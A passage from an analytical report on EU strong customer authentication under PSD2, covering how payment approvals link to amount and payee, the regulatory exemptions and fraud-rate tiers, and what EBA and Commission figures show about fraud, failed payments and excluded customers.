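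The researcher Andreas Gutmann raised the problem on Bentham's Gaze in June 2018, while the feature was still in testing. Apple then changed it to show any sum of money it found in the text. In October, *When Convenience Creates Risk* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) reported that this was not enough, because the suggestion still left out the payee. A trojan could change the account without changing the €120, and a customer who followed the phone's suggestion would probably not notice. The post demonstrated the attack in a simulation and reported no real thefts. Gutmann's research project involved OneSpan, which sells competing approval technology, but anyone with such a phone could check the main observation.

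Banks had little control over the feature. It looked for words such as "code" in the text. A bank could try to avoid these words, but they also help customers understand what the message is for. A bank could mix letters with the digits to stop the phone from recognising the code, but this would make the code harder to type by hand. Apple could at any time change how its software recognised codes, and users could not turn the feature off.

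A text message that displayed the payment could satisfy the bank's side of the rule while another company's software hid most of the message. Approval apps avoid this problem because the bank can put the amount and payee on the same screen as the approve button. But they also reduce approval to a tap or a look at the camera, so the customer no longer has to handle the details. Barclays customers with a 2009 card reader had to type the account number and the amount into it, so they could hardly approve a payment without attending to both.

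### Does a pause help?

Even a payer who ignores the details may benefit from having to stop. *When Friction Helps* (Chen, Lougaris and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Connect Four game run on a blockchain, a shared and permanent record of transactions. In one version, players had to confirm each move in their cryptocurrency wallet, the software that holds their keys and signs their transactions. In the other, the software signed every move automatically.

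The 109 participants preferred the automatic version and believed they played better with it. The main comparison used 39 people who played both versions in a balanced order. They won 21.2% of their games with confirmation and 9.5% without it. Their moves, scored by a program from 0 to 1, were also slightly better with confirmation (0.698 against 0.647).

Of 66 moves that players cancelled and replaced in the confirmation window, the new move was better in 30 cases, equally good in 21 and worse in 15. The researchers suggest that the pause gave players time to reconsider, and that signing reminded them that the move was final.

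The difference in wins is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and a game move is very different from a payment. Nobody tampered with the moves, so the experiment did not test whether people notice false details. Still, players did worse without confirmation, even though they found it more frustrating and thought it made mistakes more likely. This is a reason to distrust customers' own judgement of an approval step.

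### Letting the phone do the comparing

In 2010, Alzomai and colleagues proposed a way to spare customers from comparing long numbers. The customer photographs the payment details on the computer screen, and software on the phone compares them with the bank's text message. If a trojan has sent the bank a different account number while leaving the original on the screen, the phone raises an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the trojan would have to show the false number on the computer screen too, where the customer might notice it.

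Twelve people took 60 photographs in a trial, and the phone read 49 of them (about 82%) correctly. With the other 11, the customer would have had to retake the picture or deal with a false alarm. The trial used an iPhone 3GS, and cameras and text recognition have improved greatly since, so the error rate is out of date. The method still requires the customer to photograph every payment, and it fails if malware controls both devices.

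### Details that mean nothing to the payer

OneSpan, in its article on Helsinki Fintech's site, reads the technical standards as requiring "What You See Is What You Sign". On this reading, a bank cannot show only a session number or a fingerprint of the payment, because the customer would not understand what they were approving. An account number alone is only a little better. It identifies the payee exactly for the bank, but most people would not recognise their plumber's account number, so they could check that two numbers match and still not know who will receive the money.

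People who rely on such numbers can be tricked into paying the wrong recipient, as happens with cryptocurrency. Wallets shorten the long addresses that serve as account numbers, and users often look only at the first and last characters, as *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains. Criminals create an address with the same beginning and end as one the victim has used, then make a tiny or empty transfer so that the false address appears in the victim's payment history, where the victim may later copy it by mistake. This attack, known as address poisoning, needs no malware. The wallet displays the payment accurately, and the signature is valid for exactly the address the victim chose.

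*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong et al., 2025) counted 270 million attempts against 17 million targets, and 6,633 incidents in which victims lost a total of at least $83.8 million. About one attempt in 41,000 succeeded, with an average loss of more than $12,000. Bank customers are less exposed, because criminals cannot generate millions of bank accounts to find one that looks like the intended payee's. But checking only the ends of a long number would be just as risky with an IBAN if a thief had a similar one.

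A better description can help people decide what to approve. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, gave experienced wallet users six simulated requests to sign, two of them highly risky. One group saw a copy of an ordinary wallet screen with technical data. The other also saw a plain-language summary and a coloured risk label. The second group decided correctly 84.2% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the first. The approval rate for a request for unlimited access to the user's tokens was 9.8% in the second group and 36.5% in the first. For a phishing request, it was 17.7% in the second group and 32.7% in the first.

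The study involved no real money. Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group, but the percentages for the individual requests fit groups of 52 and 51. The study also tested the explanation and a warning together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from understanding. Participants mentioned the risk labels more often than anything else. The new screen also reduced approvals of a medium-risk request to move tokens between networks, from 73.1% to 51.0%. One participant worried that a wrong explanation would be worse than none, which is a danger if people stop checking the underlying details.

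An ordinary bank transfer needs less explanation than a wallet request. The amount is already clear, and a payee's name would tell the customer more than the account number does. Batches are harder to display, because nobody will read 5,000 names. OneSpan suggests showing the payees with the riskiest payments, a random selection of payees, or only those the customer doesn't already trust.

Showing a random selection works only against large-scale tampering. If the bank shows 20 of the 5,000 payees and a criminal has replaced one, the false payee has a 0.4% chance of appearing. If the criminal has replaced 500, the chance that at least one appears is about 88%, though the customer must still recognise it as wrong. Showing the riskiest payments is more promising against a single large theft, if the bank's ranking picks out the false one.

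The customer also needs something reliable to compare the display with. Hackenjos and colleagues mention attacks in which criminals alter a digital invoice before the customer pays it. The customer then orders a payment to the criminals' account, sees the same account number on the phone and the invoice, and approves it. No approval scheme can prevent this if the only copy of the original details is on an infected device. Unless the bank checks whether the name and the account match, the customer would have to find the plumber's account number somewhere else, such as on an earlier paper bill.

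## Deciding which payments may skip the approval

European law doesn't require payers to approve every payment with strong customer authentication (SCA). In 2024, they used it for about 40% of electronic card payments by number and 64% by value, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EBA and the European Central Bank. For credit transfers, which move money from one bank account to another, the figure was about 77% by value.

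When a provider skips SCA, the payer also loses dynamic linking, because there is no authentication code to bind to the amount and payee. But payers are interrupted less often, and if Hackenjos and colleagues are right that frequent requests cause fatigue, they may also read the remaining requests more carefully. Choosing which payments can go without the protection is difficult.

Nearly all the exemptions in the technical standards are optional, so a provider may require SCA even for a €3 purchase. In a card purchase, the shop's provider can propose some exemptions, but the payer's provider makes the final decision. It can still require SCA or decline the payment, as the trade publication The Paypers explained in its account of an EBA opinion.

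### Small payments

Article 16 lets a provider skip SCA for a remote payment of up to €30. A limit on each payment would not stop a thief from making hundreds of small payments, so the article also requires that the earlier remote payments since the payer last used SCA either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

Both conditions count only the payments before the current one. Taken literally, they let a thief who starts just after the owner has used SCA make four €30 payments (€120) under the €100 limit, or six (€180) under the five-payment limit, before the provider has to ask for SCA.

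For contactless payments in shops, Article 11 sets higher limits of €50 per payment and a running limit of €150 or five payments. A thief in a shop needs the card or phone itself and cannot try thousands of stolen card numbers from a computer. Article 12 sets no limit on the amount for transport fares and parking fees paid at machines without staff. The EBA explains that SCA may not be workable at a toll gate.

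### Payees and payments the payer has already approved

A payer can put a landlord or a relative on a list of trusted payees at their bank. Creating or changing the list requires SCA, but Article 13 then lets the bank skip SCA for payments to anyone on the list. The payer has approved the payee but not an amount, and the article sets no maximum. One false entry could therefore put the whole account at risk, unless the bank's fraud monitoring catches the payment or the bank asks for SCA anyway.

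Article 14 is stricter because it fixes both the payee and the amount. A tenant who sets up a monthly payment of €600 completes SCA once, and the provider may skip it for later payments in the series. If the rent rises to €620, the tenant must authenticate again, because changing the series also requires SCA.

Article 15 exempts transfers between accounts that the same person holds with the same provider. A thief who has broken into a customer's online banking could use this exemption to move the victim's savings into the victim's current account. The money would still belong to the victim, and the thief would need another payment to take it out.

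Companies often pay through automated systems, with nobody present to enter a code. Article 17 exempts dedicated payment processes from SCA if they are open only to customers who are not consumers. The national regulator must also be satisfied that the other protections in the process make it at least as secure as PSD2 requires.

The standards also allow banks to show customers their balance and the last 90 days of payments without SCA for up to 180 days after they last used SCA for this purpose. Banks can choose whether to use the other exemptions, but they must skip SCA when customers view this information through another firm's account information service, unless they have documented reasons to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent access.

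### Payments that the merchant starts

Suppose an electricity company charges a customer's card each month for the power they used. The customer is not present to authenticate, and the exemption for recurring payments does not apply because the amount changes. The company can instead use a merchant-initiated transaction, which it starts alone under a mandate the customer gave earlier.

PSD2 requires SCA when the *payer* initiates an electronic payment. Merchant-initiated transactions fall outside that requirement, so the provider needs no exemption and is not bound by the exemptions' amount limits. The payer must authenticate when granting the mandate, but no authentication code links that approval to the amount of a later charge, such as €94 in March. If a charge is unexpectedly high, the payer has to claim a refund afterwards.

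An ordinary online card purchase needs either SCA or an exemption, even though the shop sends the request for money. The EBA regards the payer as initiating the payment through the payee.

Providers seem to misclassify some payments. In 2024 they reported 22% of remote card payments without SCA as merchant-initiated and another 26% as outside the requirement for other reasons. One legitimate reason is that the other provider is outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The EBA considers the 26% high and wants further investigation into whether providers applied the rules correctly.

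The PSR, which still needs Parliament's final vote, would write the distinction into the law itself. Under the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), a payment started by the payee could skip SCA only if the payer had no interaction or involvement in starting it. Setting up a mandate for such payments remotely would require SCA if the payment provider took part in the setup.

The PSR would create a similar arrangement for credit transfers. A bank could pay a varying bill at the payee's request if the payer had used SCA to approve an agreement on the frequency and amounts. The agreement would have to state the circumstances in which the amounts could change.

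### Payments that look safe

An earlier draft of the technical standards drew 224 responses raising more than 300 issues, according to Mondaq's *PSD2 EBA dials up flexibility to achieve a more balanced approach*. The EBA then added two exemptions. The more important one was for payments that the provider itself assesses as low-risk. Providers now use this *transaction risk analysis* more than any other exemption for remote card payments, and it accounted for about 29% of those made without SCA in 2024.

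Under Article 18, the provider must examine each payment in real time. It cannot use the exemption if it finds any of these warning signs:

- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer
- unusual information about the payer's device or software
- malware in the session
- a known fraud pattern
- an abnormal location for the payer
- a high-risk location for the payee

The provider must also combine factors such as the customer's past spending into a risk score for each payment. The standards leave the formula and the passing score to the provider.

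To exempt a payment, the provider needs a low fraud rate of its own as well as a good score for the payment. The higher that rate, the smaller the payments it may exempt. The last column of this table converts the permitted card fraud rates into euros for a bank with €200 million of remote card payments in a quarter.

| Largest payment that may skip SCA | Highest permitted fraud rate, remote credit transfers | Highest permitted fraud rate, remote cards | Permitted card fraud on €200 million |
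|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.015% | 0.13% | €260,000 |
| €250 | 0.01% | 0.06% | €120,000 |
| €500 | 0.005% | 0.01% | €20,000 |

Article 19 defines the fraud rate as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling period of 90 days. The calculation includes payments made with SCA as well as exempted ones. A fraudulent payment still counts if the bank later recovers the money.

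Suppose €100,000 of the bank's €200,000,000 in card payments was fraudulent, a rate of 0.05%. This is below the 0.06% limit for payments of up to €250 but above the 0.01% limit for payments of up to €500, so the bank may skip SCA for low-risk card payments of up to €250 but not for larger ones.

### When the fraud rate rises

If fraud at the same bank rises to €140,000 the next quarter and the total stays at €200 million, the rate becomes 0.07%. This exceeds the limit for the €250 tier, so the bank must report it to its regulator immediately and describe how it intends to bring the rate down.

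If the rate is still 0.07% in the following quarter, the bank must immediately stop using the exemption for payments above €100. It may still use the exemption below that amount, because the €100 tier allows fraud of up to 0.13%. To regain the €250 tier, the bank needs one quarter at or below 0.06% and must give the regulator evidence of the improvement before using the exemption for those payments again.

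On its own, Article 18 would end the €250 exemption as soon as the fraud rate passed 0.06%. Article 20 requires the bank to stop using the exemption only after the rate has been above that limit for two consecutive quarters. This gives the bank time to deal with a temporary rise, but criminals can exploit a weakness for months in the meantime.

A bank might also miscalculate its fraud rate or build a poor risk model, so Article 3 requires an audit of the method, the model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year. The auditor must know about IT security and payments and be operationally independent. An external auditor must carry out the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that, or more often if the regulator asks.

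Even an accurate fraud rate can be low when fraud is high among the payments that skip SCA, because it covers all the bank's remote card payments. Suppose €150 million of the original €200 million went through SCA, with €30,000 of fraud, and the other €50 million skipped it, with €70,000 of fraud. The overall rate is still 0.05%, so the bank keeps the €250 tier. But the rate among the payments that skipped SCA is 0.14%, more than twice the permitted 0.06%.

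Article 21 requires the bank to record fraud separately for each exemption every quarter, so a regulator who asked for the figures would see how fraud differs between exemptions. The rule that makes the bank stop using an exemption is based on an overall fraud rate instead. One advantage of an overall rate is that a bank cannot improve it by moving fraudulent payments from one exemption to another.

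The technical standards required the EBA to review the permitted rates by March 2021, but the consolidated version of September 2023 still contains the original rates. The PSR would have the EBA draft new exemptions. These could depend on the fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer, so the current tiers may not remain.

### Fraud under each exemption

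The EBA report breaks down fraud in remote card payments by the provider's reason for not applying SCA. The percentages below show fraud as a share of the total value of payments in each category.

| Reason for not applying SCA | Second half of 2022 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| Secure corporate process | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Low assessed risk | 0.11% | 0.08% |
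| Small payment | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| Merchant-initiated transaction | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Other | 0.14% | 0.16% |

The EBA compares such rates with 0.033%, the fraud rate for all card payments in 2024. Payments in shops lower that average, because they made up almost three-quarters of card spending and had a fraud rate of only 0.007%. Most of the exemptions look bad against this average, and the EBA suggests that criminals may be targeting payments likely to qualify for an exemption.

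For remote card payments alone, the fraud rate in 2024 was 0.091%. The 0.08% rate for risk analysis is slightly better than this average, but more than twice 0.033%. Small payments, recurring payments and merchant-initiated transactions are still worse than the remote average, but by a much smaller margin than when compared with 0.033%.

The 0.091% is still an imperfect benchmark. It covers all of 2024, and card fraud was somewhat lower in the second half than in the first. It also includes payments through providers outside the EEA, where card fraud is much more common and SCA may not be compulsory.

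The comparison also doesn't show whether skipping SCA was safe. Providers use the risk analysis exemption for payments that look safe, which should make fraud rarer than average, but those payments also lack the protection of SCA. If their fraud rate is close to the average, providers may have selected well but lost the benefit to the missing protection, or they may have selected poorly. A provider could learn more by sending a random sample of its low-risk payments through SCA and comparing their fraud rate with that of the low-risk payments that skipped it.

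For small payments, the fraud rate matters less than the amount at stake. At a rate of 0.11%, the expected loss on a €30 purchase is about three cents, and the running limit caps what a thief can take from one payer. Merchant-initiated transactions have a similar fraud rate but no such limit.

The low figure for trusted payees is recent. Two years earlier, trusted payees had the highest rate in the table, and the EBA does not explain the fall. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that a list of trusted payees is safe.

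Credit transfers give more reason for caution about such lists. In the second half of 2024, transfers to trusted payees had a fraud rate of 0.004%, the highest of any exemption, compared with 0.001% for all credit transfers. Criminals may be tricking payers into adding an account to the list, after which the bank may let further payments through without SCA, but the report does not test this explanation. Fraud still accounted for only €4 of every €100,000 sent to trusted payees.

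Transfers to oneself had a fraud rate of 0.002%, which is puzzling because the money stays with the same owner. The EBA warns that providers sometimes misclassify payments, which could explain some of the reported fraud. Secure corporate processes, the exemption that banks use most for remote credit transfers, had a fraud rate of only about 0.0001%.

Banks rarely use risk analysis for credit transfers, although the average fraud rate is low enough for the €500 tier. The EBA suggests that they put security ahead of convenience. A provider with the average fraud rate for remote card payments, 0.091%, would qualify only for the €100 tier, if its rate calculated under Article 19 were the same.

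Risk analysis worked much less well for electronic money, a stored balance such as the one on a prepaid card. In 2024, the payments that providers exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.142%, about seven times the 0.020% rate for all remote electronic money payments. Evidently, either providers were poor at identifying safe payments or criminals had learned which payments would be exempted.

### Who pays when the provider skips SCA

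Under Article 74(2) of PSD2, if a payer's provider did not require SCA, the payer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. If the provider did require SCA, the payer may have to bear up to €50 after someone uses a lost or stolen card, and the whole loss if they were grossly negligent.

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details for a €180 purchase, and the bank exempts it as low-risk. The bank must refund the cardholder, even if the cardholder had carelessly posted a photograph of the card online. The bank may be able to recover the money from the shop or the shop's payment provider, because Article 74(2) also requires whichever of them fails to accept SCA to compensate the bank.

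This gives the payer's bank a financial reason to assess the risk carefully. At a fraud rate of 0.08%, the expected loss on a €180 purchase is about 14 cents. The bank can weigh that against the inconvenience of SCA and the chance that the customer abandons the purchase. It has much less reason to skip SCA for a payment it considers suspicious.

Skipping SCA can still harm the payer, even with the refund. Without an approval screen, they may learn of the payment only from their bank statement, and they have to notice and report it to get the money back. Different rules apply if a criminal persuades the payer to make the payment.

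The PSR would also require the payer's provider to check a payment for signs of fraud before executing it, and the payee's provider to check it before making the money available, whether or not the payer used SCA. Under the text from the Council of the EU, if the payer's provider could not show the payer that both checks had been made, it would have to refund the payment even if the authentication code was valid, unless the payer had acted fraudulently.

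## Measuring what the rule did to fraud and to sales

Strong customer authentication (SCA) has been compulsory since September 2019, so its effect should now be visible in European fraud figures. The fullest figures are in the 2025 report by the EBA and the European Central Bank, which also breaks fraud down by exemption. They show how much fraud remained under the rule. It is harder to estimate how much there would have been without it, and harder still to isolate the effect of dynamic linking.

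### What the fraud report counts

PSD2 requires banks, payment institutions and electronic money institutions to report data on payment fraud to a national authority, which sends totals to the EBA and the European Central Bank. The EBA report covers the EU, Iceland and Norway over the six half-years from January 2022 to December 2024. Its card figures cover payments made anywhere in the world with cards issued in these countries.

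A payment counts as fraudulent if a criminal placed the order, altered an order the payer had placed, or deceived the payer into placing one. Providers can report only the fraud they know about, and they don't always have to investigate whether a direct debit they refund within eight weeks was fraudulent. Thirteen countries reported no direct debit fraud.

Providers also correct their earlier data, so the EBA warns against comparing one edition of the report with another. It already knows that Lithuania's 2024 figures are too high and Hungary's figure for credit transfers is too low. These errors hardly affect the European totals, since Lithuania accounts for only 3% of the reported fraud in credit transfers. A more serious limitation is that full coverage begins in 2022, after regulators had started enforcing SCA for online card payments, so the report has no period from before enforcement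 to compare against.

Fraud totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, which was €602 million or 17% more than in 2023.

| Type of payment | Fraud in 2024 | Change from 2023 | Fraud per €100,000 paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | €2.5 billion | +24% | About €1 |
| Card payments | €1.3 billion | +4% | €33 |
| Direct debits, cash withdrawals and electronic money | €349 million | +26% | €1 to €18, depending on the type |
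| All | €4.2 billion | +17% | About €2 |

In its press release, the EBA (2025) called the overall fraud rate stable at around 0.002% of the value of all payments. Rounding could hide a large relative change, since a rise from 0.0017% to 0.0020%, almost a fifth, would still appear as 0.002% in both years. In 2024, the rates for credit transfers, direct debits and cash withdrawals rose, while those for cards and electronic money fell.

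Card fraud is more frequent than credit transfer fraud, but the amounts are smaller on average. There were about 17 million fraudulent card payments in 2024, averaging €76, and about 1.2 million fraudulent credit transfers, averaging €2,155.

### Card payments with and without SCA

In 2024, card payments without SCA within the European Economic Area (EEA) had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the merchant's provider was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. The EBA concludes that SCA has reduced fraud, which is probably right, but the twofold difference is a poor measure of the reduction.

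The comparison combines payments in shops with payments online. Remote card payments made up 28% of card spending in 2024 but 83% of card fraud. If the payments without SCA included a larger share of online purchases, those payments would have more fraud even if SCA had no effect.

Suppose that 20% of the spending with SCA was online and 42% of the spending without it. These shares are invented, but they fit the report's overall totals. If SCA had no effect, so that each group had the average fraud rates of 0.091% online and 0.007% in shops, the totals would be:

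- with SCA: 0.20 × 0.091% + 0.80 × 0.007% = 0.024%
- without SCA: 0.42 × 0.091% + 0.58 × 0.007% = 0.042%

The second rate is almost 1.8 times the first, close to the twofold difference the EBA found. The true shares could also have the opposite effect. Most contactless payments in shops skip SCA and have little fraud, so if they make up most of the group without SCA, the EBA's figure understates the benefit of SCA.

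The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023), which includes an evaluation of PSD2, avoids this problem by citing EBA data on remote card payments alone. In the second half of 2020, fraud per euro spent was 70–80% lower for payments with SCA than for those without. However, many banks and shops were not yet complying then, and those that were may have had better fraud controls in general. The payments without SCA also included purchases from merchants outside the EEA, which are riskier anyway.

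Providers also distort the comparison by exempting payments that look safe, which should lower the fraud rate among payments without SCA and hide part of SCA's benefit. Criminals who seek out exempt payments raise that rate. If a thief fails at a shop that uses SCA and then uses the same card details at one that skips it, the fraud rate falls in the first group and rises in the second, but total fraud stays the same. Part of the difference between the groups could therefore be fraud that moved rather than fraud that SCA prevented.

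### Seventeen times as much fraud outside the EEA

In the report, the card fraud rate was 17 times the domestic rate when the merchant's provider was outside the EEA. The EBA suggests this may be because SCA is not compulsory there, but its other figures show that the lack of SCA can explain only part of the difference.

The average fraud rate for card payments outside the EEA was 17 times the domestic rate. Among these payments, those without SCA had three times the fraud rate of those with it. If all of them had gone through SCA and had the lower rate, the average would have fallen by two-thirds at most. So even the authenticated payments outside the EEA had at least about 5.7 times the domestic fraud rate.

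Something else must make these payments riskier. The EBA mentions poor cooperation between providers in different countries, and it says chip cards have limited the use of counterfeit cards within the EEA. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, so a copied card is more useful where shops still accept the stripe. European banks issued chip cards long before PSD2, and the British card readers of 2009 depended on them.

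Fraud rates also vary widely among EEA countries, even though they apply the same law. In 2024, French cards had the highest rate, at 0.057%, and Polish cards the lowest, at 0.013%. Given this variation, it would be a mistake to attribute all of the difference between the EEA and the rest of the world to a single rule.

### Why authenticated credit transfers have more fraud

Credit transfers, by contrast, had a higher fraud rate with SCA than without it. The European Commission reported the same pattern for the second half of 2020.

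The EBA argues that this does not make SCA less effective, because banks typically require it for larger and riskier transfers, which attract criminals. It says many exempt transfers, such as payments through secure corporate processes and transfers between a customer's own accounts, are unattractive targets.

Corporate payments fit this explanation well, with a fraud rate of about 0.0001%. Companies also make large payments, so this group alone could pull down the exempt average. If corporate payments made up 80% of the value of exempt payments and the rest had a fraud rate of 0.002%, the exempt group's rate would be about 0.0005%, half the overall average.

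Transfers between a customer's own accounts do not fit the explanation, because their reported fraud rate is above the average for all credit transfers, though misclassified payments may account for some of it. The explanation therefore depends largely on companies, and is little help in judging whether an ordinary customer's transfer is safer with SCA.

The claim that criminals prefer large transfers is also hard to confirm. The average fraudulent transfer in 2024 was €2,155, less than half the average of €5,370 for all transfers. Large business payments raise the overall average, so €2,155 may still be a lot for a private customer. Comparing only consumer transfers would be more informative.

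Fraud also occurs among authenticated transfers because a customer whom a criminal deceives into paying usually completes SCA. The bank then records a fraudulent payment with valid authentication. This kind of fraud accounted for 43% of the value of credit transfer fraud in the second half of 2020 and has since become the majority. Removing it from both groups would show whether SCA works against the thefts it was meant to stop, but the EBA's published comparison combines all types of fraud.

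Fraud continued in payments subject to SCA. Credit transfers authenticated with SCA had a higher fraud rate than those without it, and the European Commission's full impact assessment found that SCA was associated with less card fraud. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2023) is therefore wrong to praise SCA's success in "eliminating fraud in payments subject to SCA". In 2025 the EBA more carefully described SCA as effective against the types of fraud it was designed to mitigate.

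### Before and after enforcement

A comparison over time avoids some of these problems because it covers payments both with and without SCA. Total card fraud fell, which would not have happened if criminals had merely moved from one group to the other.

Fraud fell after the enforcement deadline at the end of 2020. The European Commission cites EBA data showing that card issuers reported about 50% fewer fraudulent transactions in April 2021 than in December 2020. Shops' payment providers reported about 40% fewer, and the value of the fraud fell by around 30%.

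This is the best evidence that SCA reduced card fraud, but it covers only four months. Some of the decline could be seasonal, because people shop more in December than in April and the Commission reports the fall in fraud without the change in total payments.

The pandemic complicates comparisons over longer periods. Eurofi's *PSD2 review priorities* (2023) summarises a seminar at which an official said PSD2 was difficult to assess without considering the huge changes Covid brought to payments. Online shopping grew just as the rule took effect, which gave criminals more card payments to attack and banks more experience in detecting the attacks. Regulators set the same deadline everywhere, so no group of EU countries without the rule could serve as a comparison.

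### What can be credited to dynamic linking

None of this evidence isolates the effect of dynamic linking. Remote payments under the rule have either both SCA and the link or neither, so the statistics combine the benefit of checking the payer's identity with the benefit of tying the approval to an amount and a payee. Payments in shops can have SCA without the link, but they differ from online payments in too many other ways to serve as a comparison.

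The EBA report mentions dynamic linking where it discusses criminals' preference for remote payments. It says this preference supports the legislators' focus on protecting those payments. The preference is a reason to have such a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule works.

The closest measure is the category "modification of a payment order by the fraudster", which is meant for attacks like the one on the plumber's customer. In each half-year from 2022 to 2024, it made up only 1–2% of credit transfer fraud by value. That would be roughly €25–50 million in 2024, or 10 to 20 cents for every million euros transferred. For remote card payments, the share was about 1%.

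A successful rule would produce these low figures, because once banks reject altered orders, criminals switch to stealing credentials or deceiving customers.

The figures would look the same if criminals had rarely altered payment orders before the rule. Writing a trojan that can change payments on many banks' websites takes skill, and tricking someone into revealing a password may always have been easier. Some banks, including Barclays with its card readers, introduced linked codes years before the law required them, so part of the benefit may predate PSD2.

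The percentage can also fall even if losses from altered orders stay the same. Total credit transfer fraud rose from about €2.0 billion in 2023 to €2.5 billion in 2024. If altered orders had cost €30 million in both years, their share would have dropped from 1.5% to 1.2% because other fraud grew.

Banks might also misclassify some attacks. If the plumber's customer approved the false payment without reading the details, the bank's records show a valid code and no altered order. Without examining the infected computer, the bank might conclude that a criminal placed the order or that someone tricked the customer. The category could therefore miss some of the attacks that lawmakers would most like to count.

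Figures from before September 2019 would help to choose between these explanations if they gave the amount lost to altered orders per million euros of online transfers, using today's definition. If the loss fell from €3 per million then to 15 cents now, a 95% drop, dynamic linking would be a plausible cause. If it was already 15 cents, the rule had little of this fraud left to prevent. Providers began reporting some data in 2019, but the EBA has full coverage only from 2022.

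Even a 95% fall could have other causes, such as safer browsers. Figures for individual banks would be better still, because they would show whether losses fell soon after each bank introduced linked codes and stayed level at banks that had not yet introduced them. Banks could also publish how often they reject a code because the amount or payee has changed. If they rejected many codes and had few losses, that would be direct evidence that the check stops attacks. A low number of rejections would be harder to interpret, because criminals seldom keep trying something they know will fail.

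For now, the case for dynamic linking rests on the fact that an altered payment order no longer matches its authentication code. This is a strong argument that the rule protects against one kind of attack, and it doesn't depend on fraud statistics, but we can't use it to estimate how much money the rule has saved.

### Failed payments

SCA also stops purchases that customers want to make. A shopper may not have their phone to hand, a text may arrive late, or the bank's page may fail to load. Before the rule took effect, the industry predicted this would happen on a vast scale.

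The Payments Association's *Issuer Declines* (2020) forecast that, unless the industry agreed on a managed rollout, British banks would decline 25–30% of card transactions, up from 3%. It also forecast that requests for an extra check would rise from 2% to 30–50%. It put online card fraud in the UK at £310 million a year. According to The Paypers' *SCA for PSD2 could cost merchants more than EUR 100 bln*, the consultancy CMSPI predicted that strong customer authentication would cost European merchants more than €100 billion in 2021. It also estimated that authentication added one to two minutes to the checkout.

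Such forecasts help explain why regulators postponed enforcement by more than fifteen months. The delay left online shoppers without the full protection of a rule that was already law. If enforcement did cut the value of card fraud by 30% within four months, starting earlier would have prevented a good deal of theft. But starting before banks and shops were ready would also have blocked more genuine purchases.

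The EMA (2022), a trade association for electronic money firms, cited data from a card scheme for the first half of 2021. In that data, about 22% of browser-based card transactions and up to 53% of app-based ones failed to complete the extra check that the card issuer had requested. These figures don't measure how many sales shops lost.

A failed check does not always mean a lost sale, because the shopper may try again a minute later, use another card or buy the same thing in a shop. Some failures are also intended, since a thief who has a stolen card number but not the owner's phone should fail. The figures come from the first months of enforcement, when banks and shops were still correcting their systems, and the EMA wanted the industry to have more freedom over how it fought fraud. Failure rates for genuine customers alone, measured again after a few years, would be much more useful.

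### The Commission's estimate of costs and benefits

The European Commission used a study by outside contractors to estimate what SCA had cost and saved. It warned that evidence was scarce and that much of the feedback concerned SCA's early stages.

| Item | Estimate | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs for banks and other account providers | €3.9 billion | Once |
| Set-up costs for merchants | €0.8 billion | Once |
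| Set-up costs for other payment firms | €0.3 billion | Once |
| Value of failed transactions | Up to €33.5 billion | Once |
| Reduction in fraud | About €0.9 billion | Every year |

The €0.9 billion annual reduction in fraud would cover the €5 billion of set-up costs in about five and a half years, leaving aside failed transactions and any running costs. Card fraud was €1.3 billion in 2024. If the whole reduction came from cards and still applied that year, card fraud would have been about 70% higher without the rule.

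The €33.5 billion is larger than these savings, but the Commission rightly says that it is not a cost. A shop that fails to sell a €100 jacket keeps the jacket, so it loses only the profit. The Commission also considers it reasonable to assume that most of these customers bought what they wanted another way. It concludes that only a small fraction of the total was a real loss, but it does not estimate that fraction.

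If customers permanently abandoned a tenth of the failed purchases and shops would have made a 10% profit on them, shops lost €335 million in profit. If customers abandoned half of the purchases and the profit would have been 20%, shops lost €3.35 billion, or nearly four years of fraud savings. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and the Commission's evidence is too limited to choose between them.

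Even if the total is right, the costs and benefits fall on different people. Shops pay for the new checkout and lose sales, while much of the saving goes to cardholders and their banks. The Commission asked payment firms, public authorities and other interested parties whether PSD2's benefits outweighed its implementation costs. Of the 66 who answered, 48 said no, including 29 from the banking sector. Their answers covered the whole directive, including the estimated €2.2 billion that banks spent on giving other firms access to customers' accounts.

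In a separate public consultation, 50 respondents, or 76%, said SCA had made digital payments safer. People who choose to answer a consultation on payment law are hardly typical customers, but the result suggests that the extra step reassured some of them.

None of these estimates gives a separate cost for dynamic linking. A bank that is already building an approval app would probably spend little more to display the amount and payee and include them in the authentication code. Most of the friction comes from having to authenticate at all.

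### Customers without a smartphone

Some people cannot complete the authentication their bank offers. Consumers and firms told the European Commission that methods relying on smartphones had excluded certain groups from online payments and even from their own accounts. The EBA identified elderly people, people with certain disabilities, people less comfortable with technology and people without a suitable device.

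The law also allows card readers, tokens and text messages, so this exclusion results from banks' choices about which methods to support. Those choices are understandable, because an app costs less than posting a device to every customer, but they shift part of the burden of security onto the customers least able to bear it. The Commission's 2023 proposal for the PSR, which still awaits Parliament's final vote, included measures to make SCA easier for people with disabilities and others who struggle with it.

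The Commission does not estimate how many people are affected, and payment data would not show the number. Someone who can no longer pay online stops appearing in the figures for failed transactions and is no longer a potential victim of online card fraud. Counting the people affected would require surveying those who have stopped paying online or never started.

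## When the payer is tricked into approving: who bears the loss

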